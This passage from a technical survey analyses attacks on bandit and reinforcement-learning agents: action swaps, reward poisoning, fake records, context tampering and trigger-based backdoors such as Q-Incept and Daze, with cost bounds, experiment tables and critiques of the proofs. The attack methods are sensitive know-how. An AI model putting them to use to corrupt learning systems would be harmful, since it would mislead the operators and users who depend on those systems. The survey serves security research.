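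*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) had already shown how to attack deep reinforcement learning agents without knowing the environment's dynamics. Its method, VA2C-P, targets policy-gradient algorithms, in which a neural network gives each action a probability and the learner adjusts the network after every batch of experience. The attacker can change the recorded states, rewards or actions before the learner uses them.

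For each batch, the attacker works out which changes would push the learner's next policy furthest towards the attacker's goal. It then predicts the next policy with and without those changes. It makes the changes only if the difference is large compared with earlier batches, which saves its limited budget for better opportunities. When the goal is to reduce the victim's reward, the attacker also trains its own network on the unaltered data to estimate how good the learner's policy really is.

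Changing a recorded action has much the same effect on the learner's data as a swap. Sun and colleagues point out that if the learner takes action $i$ and the attacker relabels it as $j$, the record looks as if the learner had chosen $j$ and the attacker had played $i$. They prefer to treat the attack as a swap because a learner could easily notice changes to its stored actions. However, an attacker who swaps must choose the action before the reward arrives, while one who relabels can wait for an unusually high or low reward and then decide which action to record it under.

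VA2C-P was tested in CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, and LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft. The target policy in both was always to go right, and VA2C-P led the learner to it whether the attack changed states, rewards or actions. CartPole has only two actions, and constant pushes to the right topple the pole. One push to the left would often delay the fall, so the target is often the worse action, a case that the theory of LCB-H excludes. VA2C-P could still succeed, perhaps because it can also interfere when the learner chooses the target action.

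The number of actions the attack changed is less clear. Sun and colleagues write that a limit of 0.1 lets the attacker flip up to 10% of the actions in a batch. But their formula divides the number of changed actions by the square root of the batch size, so at that limit it would allow only one flip in a batch of 100 actions. They do not prove a bound on the attack cost. Their black-box attacker also has more information than LCB-H. It cannot see the learner's network, but it knows which algorithm the learner runs and trains a copy on the same data. It was still effective in their tests, though less so than an attacker who could read the network directly.

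### Backdoors and the direction of the swap

Later attacks on deep learners often change actions to plant a backdoor. A learner with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger pattern appears in its observations, then takes the action the attacker chose. These attacks usually alter observations and rewards as well, so their success rates do not measure the effect of swaps alone, but they do show that the direction of the swap matters.

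TrojDRL (Kiourti et al., 2019) sometimes forces the learner to take the target action when the trigger is present. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) show why this isn't enough to make the learner prefer that action. In their example, the learner can choose between an action that leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the target action, which ends the episode with no reward. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the first action is worth 9. An attacker who keeps rewards within their normal range can add at most 1 for choosing the target action, so it is worth at most 1 however often the learner is forced to take it.

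The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, credits the target action with the results of a better one. In the theoretical version, the environment receives the best action whenever the learner chooses the target while the trigger is present. The target is then worth 10 in the example, compared with 9 for the other action. This substitution is half of the exchange attack, and it is feasible because the trigger appears in only a small share of steps. The practical version finds steps where the learner did well, inserts the trigger into the stored observation and relabels the action as the target.

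Rathbun and colleagues tested both attacks in seven environments against PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and kept the altered rewards within the normal range. The table shows how often the trained learner took the target action when the trigger was present.

| Environment | Highest share of steps with the trigger | TrojDRL | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% |
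| Safety Car | 0.1% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 5.6% | 93.2% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 1.2% | 61.6% |

The attacks also differ in how they pick steps and set rewards, so the gap between the columns isn't due to relabelling alone. Rathbun and colleagues isolated the effect of relabelling in a separate test on CAGE-2. When they removed it from Q-Incept and kept everything else, the success rate fell from 93% to below 5%. Breakout was easy for every attack, probably because a player can often do nothing for several steps without harm. Highway Merge was hardest, since the target action tends to cause a crash that ends the episode immediately.

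*TooBadRL* (2025) periodically overrides the learner's choice with the target action and stores the action actually played. The learner's record is therefore correct, unlike in an action-manipulation attack, and the objection to TrojDRL's forced actions also applies here. *UNIDOOR* (2025) writes the target action into some of the stored records and adds a bonus for the target action and a penalty for other actions. It changes the action only at fixed intervals, because a learner that saw only rewarded examples would struggle to learn where the target action stops being right.

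Other black-box attacks do not change the actions. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, alter the reward and the reported next state separately, and test their method in a maze. They choose false states only from those that the learner's action could have led to, which makes the changes harder to notice. When an attacker swaps actions instead, the reward and next state are genuine, but the attacker cannot limit the next state in this way. In the ring world, a learner that chose to move two places right might end up two places to the left. Chance could also have taken it there, but in an environment where moves never fail, one such step would reveal the attack.

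LCB-H is still a standard reference for attacks that change only actions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites the paper that introduced LCB-H as its example of action poisoning in reinforcement learning, and also lists later work on several learners in a shared environment. LCB-H needs a finite list of actions so that it can pick the worst one. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes this restriction.

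## Swaps when actions form a continuous range

LCB-H does not work when actions can take any value in a range, as steering angles and prices can. It gives priority to actions it has never tried, and a continuous range always contains another one, so the attacker would never play the same action twice. A single exact target is also too narrow. If the attacker wants a price of exactly €5 and the learner sets €5.001, that counts as a non-target choice and requires a swap. The attacker would have to act in practically every round, even against a learner that had found the right price.

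The later attacks solve the first problem by searching with a tree, and the second by accepting a range of actions around the target. For example, suppose a shop tests prices from €0 to €10 for an app, and the reward is the revenue per visitor on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean reward rises by 0.1 per euro up to €7 and stays at 0.7 above that. The worst price is therefore €0, and the attacker wants the shop to settle near €5.

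### A target region around the desired action

The attacker chooses a radius and leaves alone any action within that distance of the desired one. A radius of €0.25 around €5 gives a target region from €4.75 to €5.25. Some backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning also allow a tolerance. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) does so because it considers forcing exact values on the victim difficult and unnecessary, and *UNIDOOR* gives its bonus for any action within a set distance of the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2021) also targets a region, but its attacker distorts the rewards.

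Inside the region the learner receives genuine rewards, so it moves towards the region's best action rather than its centre. The shop would move towards €5.25, which earns 0.525. Just above that price, the apparent reward drops to the replacement's reward, which is close to zero. A learner that adds random noise to its choices therefore does better slightly inside the edge.

A wider region gives the attacker less control but usually lowers the attack cost, because the learner strays outside it less often and, in a one-step problem like the shop's, the gap between the region's best action and the worst action cannot shrink. If the learner's noise never shrinks, a fixed share of its choices lands outside the region, and the attack cost grows in proportion to $T$, as it does against ε-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$.

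### Searching the range with a tree

To find a bad replacement, the attacker divides the range into cells and keeps one pessimistic value per cell. This method reverses the high confidence tree (HCT) algorithm from *Online Stochastic Optimization under Correlated Bandit Feedback* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2014), which looks for the best action by following optimistic values down a tree. The attacker follows pessimistic values instead to look for the worst action.

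For a problem with a single state and a single step, the search goes as follows.

1. The tree starts with the whole range as its root and the two halves as branches. The value of each half is minus infinity.
2. When the learner chooses an action outside the target region, the attacker starts at the root and moves to the branch with the lower value until it reaches a cell that it has not yet split.
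3. It plays that cell's representative point, here the midpoint, and records the reward.
4. It recalculates the cell's lower bound,
$$L = \hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}} - \nu\rho^D,$$
where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the $N$ rewards recorded there and $\ell$ is a slowly growing logarithm. The term $\nu\rho^D$ limits how much mean rewards can differ within a cell at depth $D$ of the tree.
5. It updates the cells above. A split cell takes either its own lower bound or the lower of its two branches' values, whichever is higher. Both are valid bounds for the whole cell, and the higher one is tighter.
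6. Once the margin for noise is no larger than $\nu\rho^D$, more plays of the same point would teach the attacker little about the rest of the cell. It splits the cell in two and gives both parts a value of minus infinity.

The last term in $L$ depends on the smoothness assumption that nearby actions have similar mean rewards. In the shop, a price change of €1 moves the mean reward by at most 0.1, so the mean rewards of two prices in the same half of the range differ by at most 0.5. Without such a limit, a very bad price could lie between two good ones, and no finite number of tests would rule it out. The attacker has to know the limit beforehand. If it assumes too low a limit, it may discard the cell that contains the worst action, and if it assumes too high a limit, it wastes plays on harmless cells.

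Take $\ell = 8$, which makes the margin $2/\sqrt N$, and let every reward equal its mean. The first three splits are then:

| Split | Cell | Price played there | Plays in the cell | Replacements so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 to €5 | €2.50 | 16 | 21 |
| 2 | €0 to €2.50 | €1.25 | 64 | 109 |
| 3 | €5 to €10 | €7.50 | 16 | 208 |

The attacker first tests both halves but soon favours the cheap one, playing it 16 times and the expensive one five times. It then concentrates on the cheapest quarter. It makes its third split in the expensive half, although the price played there earns 0.7, because that cell is so wide that its lower bound, allowing for noise, is only −0.3. By then, the smaller cells near €0 have higher lower bounds.

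After 208 replacements, the attacker has still not played any price below €0.62, but its replacements have earned 0.19 on average, compared with 0.5 at the target price. The attack can therefore work long before the search gets close to the worst action.

### The lower bound tree against X-armed bandits

Bandit problems with a continuous range of arms are called X-armed bandits, where X is the set of arms. *Action-Manipulation Attack and Defense to X-Armed Bandits* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on HCT that uses a lower bound tree (LBT). The attacker replaces the learner's arms, which distorts the tree that HCT builds. HCT then frequently selects the cells that contain the target arm, and the attack cost is sublinear.

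The oracle argument for finitely many arms doesn't carry over to HCT. That argument relies on the learner's regret guarantee, and HCT's guarantee assumes that the mean reward falls off gradually around the best arm. An attack that replaces every action outside the target region breaks this assumption, because good rewards then stop abruptly at the region's edge. HCT evaluates each cell at a single point, so it finds the good rewards only when its cells are small enough for one of those points to land in the region.

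In the shop example, suppose the attacker knows that €0 is the worst price and swaps it in whenever the learner picks a price outside the target region. All cells then look equally bad, and HCT splits them evenly. With the same margin as before and a target region from €4 to €6, HCT needs 288 rounds before it tries a price inside the region. With a region from €4.75 to €5.25, it needs 18,720, because it must go two levels deeper and each level takes about eight times as many rounds as the last. The attacker makes a swap in every one of those rounds, so for this kind of learner the width of the region can matter more than the gap in rewards.

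A sublinear attack cost is a weaker result than the logarithmic one for finitely many arms. The difference also appears with data poisoning. The same team's *Data Poisoning Attack to X-armed Bandits* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) also gives a cost of order $T^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, for a data poisoning attack on HCT.

The paper on LBT also proposes a defence called RoHCT, a robust version of HCT. Luo and colleagues show that its regret depends on $Q$, an upper bound on the total attack cost, and remains sublinear in $T$. The regret can be sublinear only if $Q$ is too, because an attacker who can swap actions in a fixed share of all rounds can make a poor arm look best permanently. Liu and Lai's defence for finitely many arms also relies on an upper bound on the attack cost.

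### LCBT and its cost

In 2024 Luo and other colleagues extended the tree to reinforcement learning with a black-box attack called LCBT. The attacker keeps one tree of actions for each of the $H$ steps in an episode and divides the states into $M$ cells. Every node holds a separate Q-value estimate for each cell, and the lower bound subtracts a further allowance for differences between states in the same cell.

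The white-box counterpart is an oracle attack, which plays the worst action whenever the learner leaves the target region. Let $\pi^\circ$ be the best policy that always stays inside the region, and let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest difference, over all states and steps, between the value of $\pi^\circ$ and the Q-value of the worst action. Under this attack, $\pi^\circ$ looks optimal to the learner, and the bound on the number of swaps is the same as for the α-portion attack on a finite list of actions with $\alpha = 1$.

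For LCBT the bound has a second term, the price of the search. With probability at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$, the number of swaps is at most

$$\frac{2\left(\mathcal R_D + 2H^2\sqrt{\mathcal R_D\ln(1/\delta_2)}\right)}{\Delta_{\min}-2\eta} + \frac{18MH^2 n}{(\Delta_{\min}-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2MHK^2}{\delta_1}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes, $\mathcal R_D$ is the learner's dynamic regret, $n$ is the number of nodes in all $H$ trees at the end of the run, and $\eta$ is the most that Q-values can vary within one cell of states. The attacker needs cells small enough to keep $2\eta$ below $\Delta_{\min}$.

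Each tree grows at most on the order of $K^E$, with $E = \log 2/\log(2\rho^{-2})$. Halving a $d$-dimensional range along one dimension at a time gives $\rho = 2^{-1/d}$, so the exponent is $d/(d+2)$, which is $1/3$ for $d=1$, $1/2$ for $d=2$ and $5/7$ for $d=5$. The bound is always sublinear in $K$, but it is close to linear when $d$ is large, and $M$ also rises steeply with $d$.

The bound guarantees nothing at the scale of the experiments. The smallest experiment has $H=10$, $M=16$ and 30,000 episodes, which makes 300,000 steps. With $\delta_1=0.05$, the bound's second term would exceed 12 million swaps even if no tree had ever grown beyond its first three nodes.

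The proof for LCBT also has a gap, because it treats a biased average of later rewards as correct. Unlike LCB-H, LCBT plays its guess at the worst action every time the learner leaves the target region. It counts the later rewards in full if the learner stayed in the target region for the rest of the episode, and otherwise records them as zero, without reweighting to compensate. If the learner chooses an action in the region half the time, then at the first of ten steps LCBT counts the later rewards in only one episode out of 512. The average is far off until the learner mostly complies. Until then, LCBT ranks actions largely by their immediate rewards and would misjudge an action that has a high immediate reward but reduces later ones.

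### A slider and two vehicles

The LCBT experiments use three environments, each with ten steps per episode. In the first, a slider moves along a rod from −1 to 1. An action $a$ between −1 and 1 moves the slider by $2a$ and earns $|a|$. If the slider falls off, the episode ends with a reward of −1. The best policy moves the slider back and forth between the ends and earns 1 per step. The target policy keeps it between −0.7 and 0.7, which limits the reward to about 0.7 per step. In the second environment, a vehicle on a square of side 8 earns more the closer it is to the centre, and the target policy keeps it at least one unit away. The third environment is the vehicle task in five dimensions.

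The attacks were run against PPO and two related deep learners, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values, and TD3 is a more stable version of DDPG. After training, a 100,000-step test measured how often the learner's action fell within the target region in states that the target policy visits.

| Environment | Radius of region | Learner | Training steps | Oracle attack | LCBT |
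|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.0625 | DDPG | 300,000 | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| | | | 400,000 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| | | PPO | 300,000 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| | | | 400,000 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Vehicle, 2 dimensions | 0.31 | DDPG | 700,000 | 83.6% | 72.7% |
| | | | 800,000 | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| | | TD3 | 700,000 | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| | | | 800,000 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Vehicle, 5 dimensions | 0.497 | DDPG | 700,000 | 82.5% | 52.8% |
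| | | | 800,000 | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| | | TD3 | 700,000 | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| | | | 800,000 | 98.3% | 97.4% |

The regions cover only about 6%, 8% and 0.5% of the possible actions, so a learner could hardly have hit them this often by luck. But the tables include no learner trained without an attack. Some of the agreement in the second and third environments would exist without one, because an unattacked vehicle heading for the centre would steer much like the target policy for the first few steps.

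The paper plots the number of swaps without giving totals. The curves flatten over 300,000 steps for the slider and a million for the vehicles, and LCBT gradually becomes about as effective as the oracle attack. The attacker needed fewer swaps against TD3 than against DDPG. Luo's team attributes this to TD3 coping better with an environment that changes as the attacker revises its guesses. This can't fully explain DDPG's poor scores, because DDPG also did badly against the oracle attacker, which never changes its replacements.

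The five-dimensional result is the most surprising, because TD3 ended up in the target region 97% of the time even though the attacker had little data to learn from. LCBT divided the states into 59,049 cells, and a million steps make only 100,000 episodes, so at any given step of the episode, a cell came up fewer than twice on average. Unless the vehicle kept to a small part of the space, the attacker must have learned very little about most cells, and many of its replacements must have been close to arbitrary.

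None of the environments tests the weakness in LCBT's estimates. Falling off the rod and driving away from the centre both immediately give low rewards, so an attacker who looked only at immediate rewards would choose much the same replacements. The slider environment also violates the smoothness assumption. From the middle of the rod, an action of 0.5 takes the slider exactly to the end and earns 0.5, while a slightly larger action earns −1. This probably helped the attacker, because there is a wide range of equally bad actions to find.

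### Deep learners and random replacements

The bound on LCBT's cost is only useful if the learner's dynamic regret is sublinear. DDPG, PPO and TD3, as used in practice, have no such guarantee, so the theory cannot predict whether the attack will succeed against them. It also leaves out how they explore. If a learner adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the slider's actions, 53% of the actions fall outside a region of radius 0.0625 even when the policy chooses its centre. The flattening curves suggest that the noise in the experiments was smaller or shrank during training.

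Neural networks also generalise between neighbouring actions, so a bad reward for an action just outside the region can lower the learner's estimates for actions just inside it. This doesn't happen when the learner keeps a separate estimate for each action. The effect might push the learner towards the middle of the region or out of it, and the proofs don't cover either case.

LCBT's replacements could also be easy to notice, because it looks for the worst action anywhere in the range. A robot told to move slightly left may move sharply right. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes LCBT, describes attacks on continuous actions as stealthy because small deviations can add up to a failure over time, but LCBT does not make small changes.

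Daze, a later backdoor attack, does not need the search. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who releases a manipulated simulator for training robots. The simulator receives actions and returns states, but the victim often calculates the rewards elsewhere, so the attacker can neither see nor change them. When the trigger appears and the learner's action is too far from the target action, the simulator executes random actions for several steps. If the action is close enough, the episode continues as if the trigger had never appeared.

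Random actions are enough punishment as long as acting at random is never the best policy, which is true of nearly any task worth training a robot to do. Rathbun and colleagues prove that under this assumption, the optimal policy in the manipulated simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. They tested Daze on simulated robots with continuous actions and on Atari games, and the backdoor also worked on real wheeled robots. In one task, a robot had learned to cross an intersection safely, but it accelerated into another robot when the trigger appeared.

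## Cost and reach compared with reward poisoning

The developer of a manipulated simulator can change a robot's actions but not its rewards, which the victim calculates elsewhere. On a news site, an attacker might find it easier to reach the click records than the pages visitors see, and could poison the rewards by altering only those records. How reward poisoning compares with action swaps depends on how far each attack can move an arm's apparent mean and on the attack cost, for which papers on the two attacks use different units.

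### The lowest possible apparent mean

Jun and colleagues put no limit on how much the attacker can change a reward, so the attacker can give any arm any apparent mean. Swapping actions can only give an arm the true means of existing arms. In a plain bandit, an attacker who poisons rewards can therefore reproduce the effect of any swap by replacing the reward with one drawn from the other arm's distribution. The attacker would have to know that distribution already, because only a swap lets it sample an arm the learner did not choose.

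Real feedback is usually bounded, which narrows the difference. A click is either 0 or 1, so an attacker who alters rewards on the news site can push an article's apparent click rate no lower than 0. That is still below 0.2, the lowest rate that swapping actions can produce with the three articles used earlier.

The difference is largest when the attacker wants to promote article C, the least popular. If the attacker erases every click on A and B, their click rates appear to be 0, below C's true rate of 0.2. By the simple formula for UCB, the learner then shows A and B about 780 times each over a million visitors, and the attacker has to erase about 780 clicks in all. Swaps can only make A and B tie with C unless the attacker also interferes with C. By the earlier estimate for promoting a worst arm, breaking the tie would take nearly 140,000 swaps.

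This advantage would disappear if the site had an article that nobody clicked on, because swaps could then also lower every other article's observed click rate to 0. Neither attack could promote the unclicked article with little manipulation, since neither could make the other articles look worse than it.

When the learner uses context, reward poisoning also makes it easier to keep the rewards linear. The worst arm can change from visitor to visitor, so an attacker limited to swaps has to mix it with the target to make the rewards follow a linear rule. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by replacing every non-target reward with random noise around 0. The mean reward is then 0 in every context, which is a linear rule with all weights equal to 0.

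Their attacker doesn't need to estimate any weights. As long as the target's mean reward is positive in every context, any learner with sublinear regret eventually chooses the target almost always. LinUCB chooses non-target arms $O(\log^2 T)$ times. For swaps, the bound is $O(\log^2 T)$ if the attacker knows the weights and $O(\log^3 T)$ if the attacker must estimate them.

### What a swap is worth

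Liu and Lai count swaps, while Jun and colleagues add up the absolute changes to the rewards. A swap from an arm with a mean of 0.9 to one with a mean of 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.7, just as subtracting 0.7 from the reward would. In the earlier example with means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the oracle attack's 14 swaps equal about 10 units of reward poisoning. With ten arms and the second-worst as the target, the 1,160 swaps over ten million rounds equal about 640 units, or 0.55 per swap.

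How much one swap changes the expected reward depends on the gap between the two arms' means. Replacing an arm with a mean of 0.21 with one with a mean of 0.2 counts as a full swap, but it has the same effect on the expected reward as a reward change of just 0.01. An attack on a bandit with many poor arms therefore looks much larger when measured in swaps than in reward changes.

The conversion holds only on average. Replacing article A with C lowers the expected number of clicks by 0.4 per visitor. But if a visitor's reactions to the two articles are independent, the swap changes the outcome for 56% of visitors, because some who would have ignored A click on C. Those extra clicks raise A's apparent mean, which the attacker wants to lower. An attacker who changes rewards can reach the same apparent mean just by erasing two thirds of A's clicks.

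### Why larger reward changes can cost less

An attacker who changes rewards can also choose how far below the target arm the other arms appear. A larger gap requires a bigger change each time, but the number of times UCB pulls those arms is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the total change to the rewards is smaller.

The table shows this for the arm with mean 0.9 in the three-arm example, where the target has mean 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the run lasts a million rounds. The values hold if every reward equals its mean and the attacker is active from the first round.

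| Apparent mean of the arm | Gap below the target | Times chosen | Sum of reward changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 124 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 14 | 9.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| −0.62 | 1.12 | 1 | 1.5 |

Swaps cannot go beyond the second row, because no arm has a mean below 0.2. In the last row, one large change is enough to keep UCB away for the rest of the run. This requires a gap of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, the width of UCB's margin after a single choice, and the total cost per arm is roughly

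$$\Delta_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is now the amount by which the arm's true mean exceeds the target's.

Jun and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the length of the run, $T$, in advance can reduce the total cost to order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. The part of the cost that depends on the arms' true means then stops growing with $T$. They left open whether an attacker who doesn't know $T$ could do the same.

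*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives a reward-poisoning attack on UCB whose cost is of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, up to a factor of order $\log\log T$. The attacker starts with a moderate gap between the target arm and a non-target arm, and makes it 10% larger each time the learner returns to the non-target arm. After $n$ choices the gap is at least $3\sigma\times1.1^n$, which soon exceeds UCB's margin because that grows only with $\sqrt{\log t}$. By Zuo's bound, the learner chooses each non-target arm at most 14 times in a million rounds and 18 times in a trillion. A matching lower bound for two arms shows that no reward-poisoning attack on UCB can cost less than the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$.

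At ordinary run lengths, Zuo's attack requires modestly smaller total reward changes than the converted swaps. If every reward in the three-arm example equals its mean, and the attacker's small safety margin for the target is ignored, UCB chooses the arm with a mean of 0.9 six times in a million rounds under Zuo's attack. The reward changes add up to about 5.6, compared with about 10 for the converted swaps. Over a trillion rounds, the learner chooses the arm eight times, while the number of swaps would double to 28. The bound in Zuo's proof is looser, at about 30 units for this arm at a million rounds, so it doesn't guarantee the reduction found in this idealised calculation.

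Jun's and Zuo's attackers also do not need to find the worst arm. They compare the chosen arm's average with the target's and subtract enough from the reward to bring it below the target's. The target's average is easy to estimate because the learner chooses the target in almost every round.

The $\sqrt{\log T}$ result requires an attacker who can enter rewards of any size. On a site that records clicks, the attacker can't enter a negative reward such as −0.62. The gap between the target's average reward and another article's can then be no larger than the target's click rate, and UCB has to choose each other article on the order of $\log T$ times before that article's margin falls below the gap. The costs of both attacks therefore grow logarithmically. In the three-arm example, if rewards can't fall below 0, reward poisoning has to change five rewards, while action manipulation needs 14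 swaps.

The saving also depends on UCB avoiding an arm once the arm's record looks bad enough. An ε-greedy learner whose random exploration falls in proportion to $1/t$ still tries each arm on the order of $\log T$ times, regardless of the arm's record. Zuo proves that the reward changes against such a learner must add up to at least the order of $\Delta\log T$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two arms in the proof, so one huge change would not achieve the saving.

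### Which signal the attacker has to reach

Liu and Lai claim that swaps are harder to carry out than reward poisoning because the attacker has limited influence over the reward, and the comparison so far supports this. Whether an attacker can more easily get into a position to swap actions or to poison rewards depends on the system.

Jun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could target a large recommender system either where it matches each click to the choice that led to it or where it sends the matched records to the module that updates the policy. In both places, the attacker can see the chosen arm and change the reward in the same record, and has some time to do so because no visitor is waiting for the result.

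On such a site, swapping articles is probably harder in both senses. The attacker has to act after the site chooses an article and before the page is displayed, while the visitor waits. If it doesn't know which article is worst, it also has to read the resulting clicks.

Liu and Shroff also studied an offline version of reward poisoning, in which the attacker alters a fixed set of recorded rewards before the learner trains on it. The attacker doesn't have to be present for any of the decisions. Action swaps have no exact offline equivalent, since an attacker can't change which article a visitor saw last week. The closest substitute is to relabel the recorded actions, as some backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning do.

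For machines in the field, actions may be easier to tamper with than rewards. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drones that patrol a conservation area to deter poachers. Poachers could falsify the drones' reports or interfere with the actions they carry out. Someone who can override a drone's control signal doesn't necessarily have access to the computer that calculates its rewards. The untrusted simulator behind the Daze attack is a clearer example of access to actions without access to rewards.

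Garcelon and colleagues consider an attacker who changes the context instead of the action or the reward, for example by infecting a visitor's computer with malware and altering the browsing history that the news site reads. When LinUCB would choose a non-target article, the attacker multiplies every number in the context by the same factor. Doubling them makes the genuine reward half as large relative to the context, so the learner halves its estimate of the article's weights.

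As with a swap, the reward is real and the learner attributes it to the wrong thing. However, the attacker has to predict LinUCB's choice, so it needs to know the learner's current estimates. It also needs a lower bound on the target's mean reward to choose the factor.

The feedback may also come from outside the system. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) considers bandits that compare image generators or language models. A separate reward model scores the outputs, and its weights are often public on platforms such as Hugging Face. An attacker who alters that model before the bandit uses it can poison the rewards without intercepting anything.

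### Fake records among genuine ones

Zeng and colleagues objected that outsiders cannot intercept every round, so they studied fake data injection. The attacker adds invented records to the learner's history, each with an arm and a reward within the valid range. The learner treats them like any other record. The genuine records stay correct, so the fake ones have to outweigh them.

Fake records give the attacker two advantages over swaps. The attacker can add one for any arm at any time, but can swap only when the learner chooses the arm the attacker wants to discredit. Each fake record also raises the arm's count without using up a real visitor, which narrows UCB's confidence margin for that arm.

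In the simplest version of the attack on UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has chosen a non-target arm on the order of $\log T$ times. It then adds enough fake records with the lowest possible reward to push the arm's observed mean well below the target's. Zeng and colleagues prove that UCB then avoids the arm for a time that grows exponentially with the arm's count, long enough to last until the end of the run. They measure the cost by the number of fake records and by how far the invented rewards differ from the true means.

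Many services give a bandit a warm start, meaning that it begins with stored data instead of an empty record. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can add fake records to that data but cannot act once the bandit is running.

In the earlier example, the three arms have means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the starting data contain one genuine reward per arm, equal to that arm's mean. An attacker who knew the means could add eight zeros under the best arm and five under the worst. If later rewards also equalled their means, UCB would then choose the target, the middle arm, in every one of a million rounds. This attack uses 13 fake records, while the oracle attack uses 14 swaps, but the poisoning attacker doesn't have to do anything once the rounds begin.

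More genuine data makes this much harder. If the best arm had 1,000 genuine rewards averaging 0.9, the attacker would need about 900 zeros to discredit it. Swaps starting from the same history would produce rewards of 0.2 instead of 0, so the attacker would need about 1,500 of them. The theory for warm starts assumes that each arm has only a small, fixed number of genuine records, so it offers little guidance for a shop that launches its bandit with years of sales data.

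Under that assumption, the attack needs on the order of $K\log T$ fake records when the target's mean is clearly above the lowest possible reward. When it is close to the lowest reward, lowering the other arms is no longer enough, and the attacker also has to raise the target with fake records of the highest reward. In that case the smallest number of records that keeps UCB on the target in every round is, for large $T$, about

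$$\frac32\left(\frac{18(K-1)\sigma^2\log T}{R^2}\right)^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

where $R$ is the width of the reward range. About two thirds of the records go to the target.

This is the earlier estimate for promoting a worst arm with swaps, with $R$ in place of the gap between the best and the worst arm. The share spent on the target is also the same. The results agree because both attackers have to balance the cost of raising the target slightly against the cost of dealing with the learner's visits to the other arms. For fake records, Zeng and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Their proof doesn't cover swaps, but it makes the estimate for swaps more credible.

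Their paper also cites evidence that outsiders do this. Researchers have observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunding their purchases in return for five-star reviews. These sellers don't need access to Amazon's servers or knowledge of what its algorithm chose.

The attacks compare as follows in what they change and when.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What it has to see | When it acts |
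|---|---|---|---|
| Action manipulation | The action sent to the environment | The chosen arm, and the rewards unless it knows the worst arm | Before the action takes effect |
| Reward poisoning | The reward sent to the learner | The chosen arm and its reward | Before the learner uses the reward |
| Context attack | The description of the situation | The context and the learner's estimates | Before the learner chooses |
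| Fake records during the run | The learner's history, by adding to it | The arms' counts and observed means | Between rounds |
| Fake records before launch | The starting data, by adding to them | The starting data and the learner's algorithm | Before the first round |

### Two states where neither attack works alone

In a plain bandit, changing rewards is a more powerful attack than swapping actions. In reinforcement learning, swapping an action also changes the learner's next state, which changing the reward cannot do. Rangi and colleagues show how much this matters when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. They assume the attacker never interferes with a target action.

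Their proof uses an environment with two states and episodes of two steps. At each step, the learner can stay in its current state or move to the other one. Moving always earns a mean reward of 1. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. The attacker wants the learner to stay at every step.

A learner that starts in the first state and follows the target policy earns $0.25+0.25=0.5$. The rival policy is to move at the first step and stay at the second. An attacker who changes rewards can lower the reward for moving to 0 from its original value of 1. But moving takes the learner to the second state, where staying is a target action, so the attacker has to leave the reward for staying there at 0.6. The rival policy therefore earns at least 0.6, more than the target policy.

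An attacker who can swap actions can replace the move with staying. The learner then earns 0.25, remains in the first state, and earns another 0.25 by staying at the second step. The rival policy is now worth 0.5, the same as the target.

| Attack at the first step | First reward | State at the second step | Second reward | Value of the rival policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | second | 0.6 | 1.6 |
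| Reward change | 0 | second | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Swap | 0.25 | first | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | first | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A tie is not enough, because it does not make the learner favor the target policy. Rangi and colleagues conclude that neither kind of attack is guaranteed to succeed by itself.

This is consistent with the logarithmic attack cost that Liu and Lai proved for LCB-H, because their theorem requires a worse action than the target's in every state and at every step. In the first state, at the first step, the target's action, staying, has a Q-value of 0.5 under the target policy, and moving has a Q-value of 1.6, so staying is the worst action. The same is true in the second state and at the second step. The difference they call $\Delta_{\min}$ is therefore 0, and the theorem excludes this example.

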